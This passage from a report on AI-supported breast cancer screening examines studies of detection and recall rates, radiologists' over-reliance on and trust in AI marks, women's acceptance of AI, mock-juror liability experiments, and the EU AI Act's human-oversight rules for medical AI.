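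The design favours the reading with AI, though. The study counted only the 140 cancers found at screening, all of which breast radiologists had recalled when reading with AI. If a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion because the AI had not marked the image, the woman might not have had further tests, and her cancer would not have counted as a miss. Radiologists also looked at every image a second time, which could have helped even without AI.

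The general radiologists gained more from AI. With it, they found 25 more cancers and recalled 117 more healthy women, or about five for each additional cancer, far fewer than the 18 to 35 that Dutch readers seem to accept. Even with AI, they found slightly fewer cancers than the AI alone and recalled significantly more women. The difference in cancers could be due to chance, but on these figures they would have done at least as well by recalling exactly the women the AI flagged.

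An American study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 also found that general radiologists benefited most from AI. Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists to Detect Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that the detection rate of 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations when they used DeepHealth software. The 35 breast imaging specialists had a similar rate with the software, 4.76, which was not significantly different from their rate without it.

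The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. They recalled about 10 to 13 more healthy women for each additional cancer they found, depending on which published rates are used. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%.

The clinics introduced a second measure alongside the AI's marks, so these results do not show how well the general radiologists used the marks. If a radiologist did not recall a woman whose examination the AI had classified as suspicious, the system sent the examination to a breast imaging expert for a "Safeguard Review". Some of the additional detections may have come from these experts correcting general radiologists who had dismissed correct alerts. The researchers also think that knowing about the review may have affected how many women the radiologists recalled.

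The conference abstract *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* reports a non-randomised comparison of examinations from September 2021 to May 2022 with others from August to December 2022. The researchers adjusted for differences among the women and among the radiologists, but other changes during those months could have affected the results. They also had no data on interval cancers, so they could not tell whether radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI left unmarked.

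The study's lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a company announcement, also cites a 21.6% rise in detection from an earlier study, ASSURE. Both studies drew on the same rollout of the software at American clinics, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

### Results from other programmes

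Denmark had similar results when it introduced AI into screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Early CAD had caused many more false alarms and found hardly any more cancers. But the Danish figures also compare periods before and after the change, and in Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use the AI.

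*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined studies published up to the end of 2025. In five non-randomised studies, programmes using AI found 22% more cancers on average (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). In three randomised or paired trials, the average increase was 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more. Ciurescu and colleagues note that non-randomised studies would be expected to show larger and more precise gains if other differences between the groups had inflated the results.

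The warning is fair, but the comparison does not show that such bias occurred. MASAI, the only randomised trial of the three, found a larger increase than the average non-randomised study. The average for the three trials is lower because it includes paired trials such as ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI acted as a separate reader and radiologists dismissed most of its alerts in consensus discussions. How a programme uses AI may explain as much of the difference as study design does.

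Some trials let AI replace more of the human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a paired trial of 31,301 women that tested whether AI could remove low-risk examinations from human reading. This strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. As with Vara's autonomous triage, only the AI could detect a cancer on the examinations that radiologists did not read.

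A much larger trial, involving nearly 700,000 women over three years, has just begun in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). English programmes screen women every three years, and the London data that Warren and colleagues used contained about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If half the women in the new trial have AI-supported screening and the rate is similar, the half screened without it should have about 1,000 interval cancers, roughly enough to confirm a 12% reduction.

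### Misses that a good average can hide

The MASAI results limit how much overall harm over-reliance on AI could have done. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to about 3 additional interval cancers per 10,000 women. This limit applies to the combined effect of all the changes, including the loss of the second reader for most women and any help from correct marks.

Within that total, some women could have been worse off. If a woman with cancer had a score of 9 or less, one radiologist read her mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist had seen the reassuring score. In the Norwegian cohort described earlier, two radiologists found 48 cancers among about 105,000 women with scores of 1 to 9. At that rate, two radiologists would have found about 22 cancers among the women with those scores in MASAI's AI group.

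If single readers in MASAI had missed half of those 22 cancers, 11 women would have lost an early diagnosis. The overall results could still have looked excellent, because radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group. The example is a rough guide, since the Norwegian researchers used a newer version of Transpara and a different group of women. The CAD experiments suggest a smaller loss of about one additional missed cancer per 10,000 women, which would be about five women in the AI group.

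Researchers could look for such losses by running Transpara on the control group's mammograms, then comparing the number of low-scoring cancers found by one radiologist with AI to the number found by two radiologists without it. Because the groups were randomly assigned, a much lower number with AI would show that the AI-supported system was more likely to miss these cancers.

Even that comparison could not show whether over-reliance caused the misses, because the lack of a second reader could also cause them. MASAI tested the AI's sorting of examinations, scores and marks on suspicious areas together. Neither MASAI nor the other trials described here randomly varied how much readers relied on the AI. A trial could vary this indirectly by sending every low-scoring examination to one reader and randomly choosing whether that reader sees the score before giving an answer, afterward or not at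 all.

The good results also come from particular settings. In Hall's interviews about MASAI, Wendie Berg noted that the trial took place at four Swedish centres, and Amy Patel questioned whether its results would apply to American radiologists. Equipment matters too, as the Swiss and Scottish data showed. A clinic whose machines produce much lower scores than MASAI's would send more cancers to a single reader, even if its radiologists used the AI in the same way.

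### Reliance and skill over years of use

MASAI covered only one round of screening, and Stamatia Destounis told Hall that it is still unclear whether its benefits will last. Readers could come to rely on the AI differently with practice, and they might lose some of their ability to read without it.

Studies of the older software give limited evidence on whether radiologists' reliance on it changes over time. At the seven early American facilities, which had used CAD for an average of 18 months, its effect on accuracy did not change significantly over time. Lehman and colleagues repeated their analysis without each radiologist's first year of CAD use and got much the same results. So more practice did not make CAD useful, but there is no clear sign that relying on it became more harmful either.

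The same data allow a rough check on whether using CAD erodes radiologists' skill. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of their examinations. If such frequent use had badly damaged their ability to find cancers alone, their unaided sensitivity should have been low. It was 89.6%, compared with 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study, including those by radiologists who never used CAD. Their unaided specificity was lower, at 89.6% compared with 91.4%, so their sensitivity may have been higher simply because they recalled women more readily.

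This is only weak reassurance about today's AI. CAD gave so many false marks that radiologists had to keep judging images for themselves, but they get less practice disagreeing with a program that is usually right. AI-supported screening also removes the second reader from most examinations, so readers have fewer chances to learn from a colleague who noticed something they missed.

A screening programme could monitor reliance and skill by asking its readers to assess a new set of past mammograms each year, half with AI and half without. Falling accuracy on the half read without AI would suggest a loss of skill. If that accuracy held steady but readers using AI increasingly missed cancers it had left unmarked, growing over-reliance would be the more likely problem. The programme would also need a comparison group that continued to work without AI, because readers' performance can also change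 with age, workload and staff turnover.

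## Stated trust, patients' views and legal pressure

Asking clinicians whether they trust the software is much quicker than tracking their decisions for years. But what they do with a mark may also depend on how they expect the patient to react and whether they fear a lawsuit.

### What radiologists say about trusting AI

Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in Mammography Screening*, surveyed the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, while the MASAI trial was still enrolling women. Of the society's 105 members, 47 replied, most of whom had more than 11 years in breast imaging. Twenty-five (53%) said they would trust AI assessments of screening mammograms to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain and 4 would trust them little. Nearly half had never used AI at work, so they were predicting how much they would trust it.

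Radiologists' experience with AI was not clearly related to how much they trusted it. The correlation was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.25), which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

Fourteen of the Swedish radiologists thought there was little risk of radiologists becoming overconfident in AI, 13 thought the risk was fairly high or high, and 20 were unsure. Some commented that inexperienced colleagues were most at risk. That is partly right, but the NHS readers who missed many more cancers when the AI did not mark them had a median of 14 years' experience.

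Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich about AI in radiology generally. All had used it in clinical work or research. Seven raised automation bias or dependence on AI, usually as a future danger rather than something they had noticed in themselves. Two worried that residents who always trained with AI would never develop their own sense of what looks normal. One expected to become more alert because catching the program's mistakes would be motivating.

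*Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) draws on focus groups with nine radiology specialists and seven residents. The participants welcomed AI as an extra reader, or as an alarm for things a tired radiologist might overlook. But they would always put their own judgement first, and one specialist said that "my opinion would be decisive".

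Only three of the 16 had worked in organised screening. One of them, from a small town, said a single radiologist reads each mammogram there, usually at night and often on Sundays. Chupetlovska and colleagues warn that heavy workloads and time pressure make AI most attractive and careful checking of its output least likely.

### What would earn their trust

Radiologists in Sweden and Serbia wanted to test the software themselves. Swedish respondents asked for tests on their own images and mammography equipment, which is sensible given how much scores varied between machines in Switzerland. The Serbian radiologists also wanted scientific validation and an independent assessment, and one wanted to try the program on "thousands and thousands of mammograms".

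Even after 5,000 screening examinations, a radiologist would have seen far more of a program's false alarms than of the cancers it missed. At MammoScreen's published rates, those examinations would include about 1,150 healthy women with a mark and only two or three women with an unmarked cancer. The radiologist could therefore come to distrust the program because of its many false marks, yet still be too reassured when it marks nothing.

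Many radiologists also wanted explanations. About three-quarters of the Swedish respondents said it would help to know what in the image had caused a score, and a similar share wanted to know about the training data. Only 36% thought information about the code or algorithms would help. Others felt that understanding these things was not their job once a program had been certified, and one pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics behind MRI images either.

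The radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich wanted to know enough about the AI to recognise when something had gone wrong. Accuracy or reliability mattered to 17 of the 18. Sixteen said their trust depended on which institution was behind the system, and most of them preferred universities and hospitals to companies. Colleagues' opinions influenced ten of the radiologists. A colleague's recommendation may not apply at another hospital, because the same program may behave differently there.

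All 18 cared about speed, and most wanted the AI's output to appear instantly or to be on screen already when they read the examination. This conflicts with the advice to read the images first. If a department delays the output to protect its readers' independent judgement, they may resent the delay.

### Why stated trust does not predict decisions

A reader's general trust in a program is too broad a measure to predict how they will respond to a single mark. Högberg and colleagues did not define trust for their respondents. One radiologist wrote that AI deserved fairly high trust on easy cases but fairly low trust when the breast tissue was difficult to assess. Two radiologists could therefore give the same answer on the questionnaire but disagree about most of the marks on dense breasts.

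Radiologists may also overestimate how well they can check the AI. Two-thirds of the Swedish respondents thought they were competent to judge whether its assessment was correct. When arbitrators in London had to make that judgment, they overruled the AI about as often for women with interval or next-round cancers as for healthy women.

The Serbian specialist's promise to rely on her own opinion is hard to test, because the AI can influence that opinion before she realises she has formed it. In the Milan experiment, breast radiologists made every final decision themselves but still followed many of the AI's wrong suggestions, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Readers who say they trust AI may also dismiss many of its alerts, as arbitrators in several programmes did.

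None of these three studies compared what radiologists said with what they later did. Researchers could test this by giving screening readers a questionnaire, then recording their opinions of each mammogram before and after they see the AI's output. If the readers who expressed the most trust also followed the most wrong marks, the questionnaire could help identify who needed support.

Stated trust may be a better guide to whether clinics use AI at all. In *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, Goh, Goh and colleagues (2025) list health care providers' lack of confidence as one barrier to its use. They report that use of more than 20 FDA-approved breast imaging programs varies widely and is generally low, though their literature search ended in January 2024.

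### Whether women accept AI without a radiologist

Most women in these surveys accept AI as an aid but want a radiologist to read their mammograms too. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey at a clinic for women with breast symptoms, 61% of respondents agreed with using AI alongside a radiologist. Two-thirds objected to AI as the only reader, and respondents generally preferred to have a radiologist involved even if the AI was faster and more accurate.

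Women at an Italian screening programme gave similar answers in 2021, according to the review *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. AI in screening appealed to 88% of them, but 94% thought a radiologist should always also interpret the images.

The Serbian focus groups included 17 women of screening age, about half of whom had never had a mammogram. Most said they would not trust an AI reading. A few would accept one if a doctor had the final say. Some thought Serbia should first fix more basic problems, such as broken equipment and difficulty getting appointments.

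These views seem to conflict with autonomous triage, now certified in Europe, in which no radiologist reads the examinations that the AI clears. But women may object less to AI that clears only the most clearly normal mammograms than to AI that reads everything. In a Norwegian survey described in AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies*, more than half were willing to join a study in which AI sorted examinations, and more than three in five were willing to join one in which it supported readers' decisions. Women who would join a study might still not accept AI in routine use, however, and those surveyed also preferred to have human readers involved.

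### When a report mentions an AI finding the radiologist rejected

Most patients want to know when AI has been involved. In a survey of 1,041 mostly Irish patients, 96% of those who answered thought patients should be told, according to AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, about 91% of respondents wanted to be told the AI's results, and a similar share wanted a full explanation if the doctor disagreed with those results. Radiologists are more divided. Of the 18 whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed, ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need if a radiologist had reviewed the result.

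Pesapane and colleagues tested how women might react to such a disagreement. According to EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, they randomly assigned 600 women attending two Milan centres for mammograms to read one of four hypothetical reports. One contained only the radiologist's opinion, and another added that the AI agreed. In the other two, the AI disagreed, and one of these included an explanatory note.

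Disagreement without an explanation lowered average trust in the radiologist from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale. The share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, and the share who would seek a second opinion from 8.7% to 50%. With the explanatory note, 25.3% felt anxious, and trust remained mostly intact. More than 85% of women in every group still approved of using AI.

The share of women who would consider legal action rose from 38.7% to 60.7% when the report did not explain the disagreement. This rise is evidence that an unexplained disagreement makes women more suspicious, but the answers can't be used to forecast lawsuits because the starting figure was already so high.

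The number of women who would receive such a report depends on which marks the clinic discloses. If it disclosed every mark that MammoScreen displays, up to 2,300 healthy women in every 10,000 could learn that the AI had disagreed with their radiologist. If half of them sought a second opinion, there would be more than 1,000 additional reviews. If the clinic disclosed only red scores, about 275 healthy women would be affected.

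Some of those second opinions would be worthwhile, though, because a few of the rejected AI findings would be cancers, as in London. A standard note explaining that AI often makes mistakes would reassure the women with cancer just as much as the healthy ones. A case-specific explanation, such as "the marked area has not changed in six years", would give a woman and her doctor something to check.

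A woman's medical history may also affect how she responds when the AI and the radiologist disagree. In the survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, participants who had previously had an abnormal mammogram were more willing to have further tests in such cases. When the AI recommended the recall, their odds of agreeing were about 11 times those of other women. The confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 46, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

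### How mock jurors judged missed findings

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Neither case involved a mammogram. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, with these results for the brain bleed:

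| What the mock jurors learned | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it most harshly when the AI had been right. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is almost perfect, and sympathise more with radiologists once they know the AI's error rate.

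In breast screening, error rates could be a strong defence for a radiologist who overruled the AI and missed a cancer. At MammoScreen's rates, about 98 of every 100 women with a mark do not have cancer, so the radiologist could show that overruling the AI is normally correct. The defence would be weaker for a red score, because about 11 of every 100 women with one have cancer. Jurors may react differently to a missed breast cancer than to a missed brain bleed.

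The same team then tested whether the way a radiologist used the AI affected perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alert for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the alert already showing, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the alert.

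This gives radiologists a legal reason to read the images before seeing the AI's output, although the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the independent first reading or from looking twice. It is unknown whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### How fear of a lawsuit could change decisions

A radiologist who dismisses an AI alert and turns out to be wrong leaves a record that a lawyer can use. Recalling a healthy woman causes her worry and further tests, but is less likely to expose the radiologist to a claim for a missed cancer. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both juror studies, told Penn State that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

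In the brain bleed case, a correct AI alert raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by about a third. If the radiologist in the earlier example gave a third more weight to missing a cancer that the AI had marked, the recall threshold for women with an AI mark would fall from 2% to about 1.5%. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect, because fear of a lawsuit is only part of why radiologists want to avoid missing cancers.

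Legal pressure might also make a radiologist who is unsure about an area the AI left unmarked feel safer dismissing it. When the AI had missed the bleed too, jurors were no harsher on the radiologist than when there was no AI, and they were much more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate. Together, these incentives would push even readers who do not trust the AI towards copying it.

Another experiment suggests that following AI advice can be legally safer than rejecting it. Researchers from Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, the researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from malpractice suits than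 many people think.

These experiments measured jurors' opinions, not whether radiologists changed their decisions. The arbitrators in Stockholm dismissed more than 95% of AI-only alerts, so any legal pressure on them was too weak to make them follow the AI. They also decided together, whereas an American radiologist usually decides alone and may feel more exposed to legal risk.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for an AI-related error. Nine of the 18 in Amsterdam and Zurich were willing to take full responsibility, four thought the developers or producers should be responsible, and four were uncertain. In the Italian screening survey, about 52% of women thought developers and radiologists shared responsibility.

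### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk. Its *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. These overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular case.

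Article 14 does not yet apply to mammography software. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and the law firm Freshfields confirms that these products include medical devices. The EU set this date in July 2026 in an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards companies need were late.

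The requirements could still change before then. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit duties under the Act, including those in Article 14, because other product laws already give equal or better protection. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, says that for now the Act's requirements will apply directly to medical AI. But Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that a separate Commission proposal would make the medical device rules the main framework.

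Older software may be exempt from Article 14 for longer. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that systems on the market before the deadline do not have to comply unless their makers change them significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. A mammography program sold in 2027 might remain exempt for years, although its makers would probably update it during that time.

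European hospitals already have a more general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendment clarifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since radiologists in an earlier experiment made about as many errors after watching a short video on AI's weaknesses as without it.

The US FDA rule described earlier leaves the judgement to the clinician and requires labelling that explains how to interpret the output. Neither this rule nor Article 14 settles how a court should treat a radiologist who overrules a correct alert.

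Professional guidance could help such a radiologist. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in their *ESR Essentials* recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, describe AI as an optional aid whose findings radiologists may always overrule. The juror experiments did not test whether hearing about such guidance would make people more lenient.
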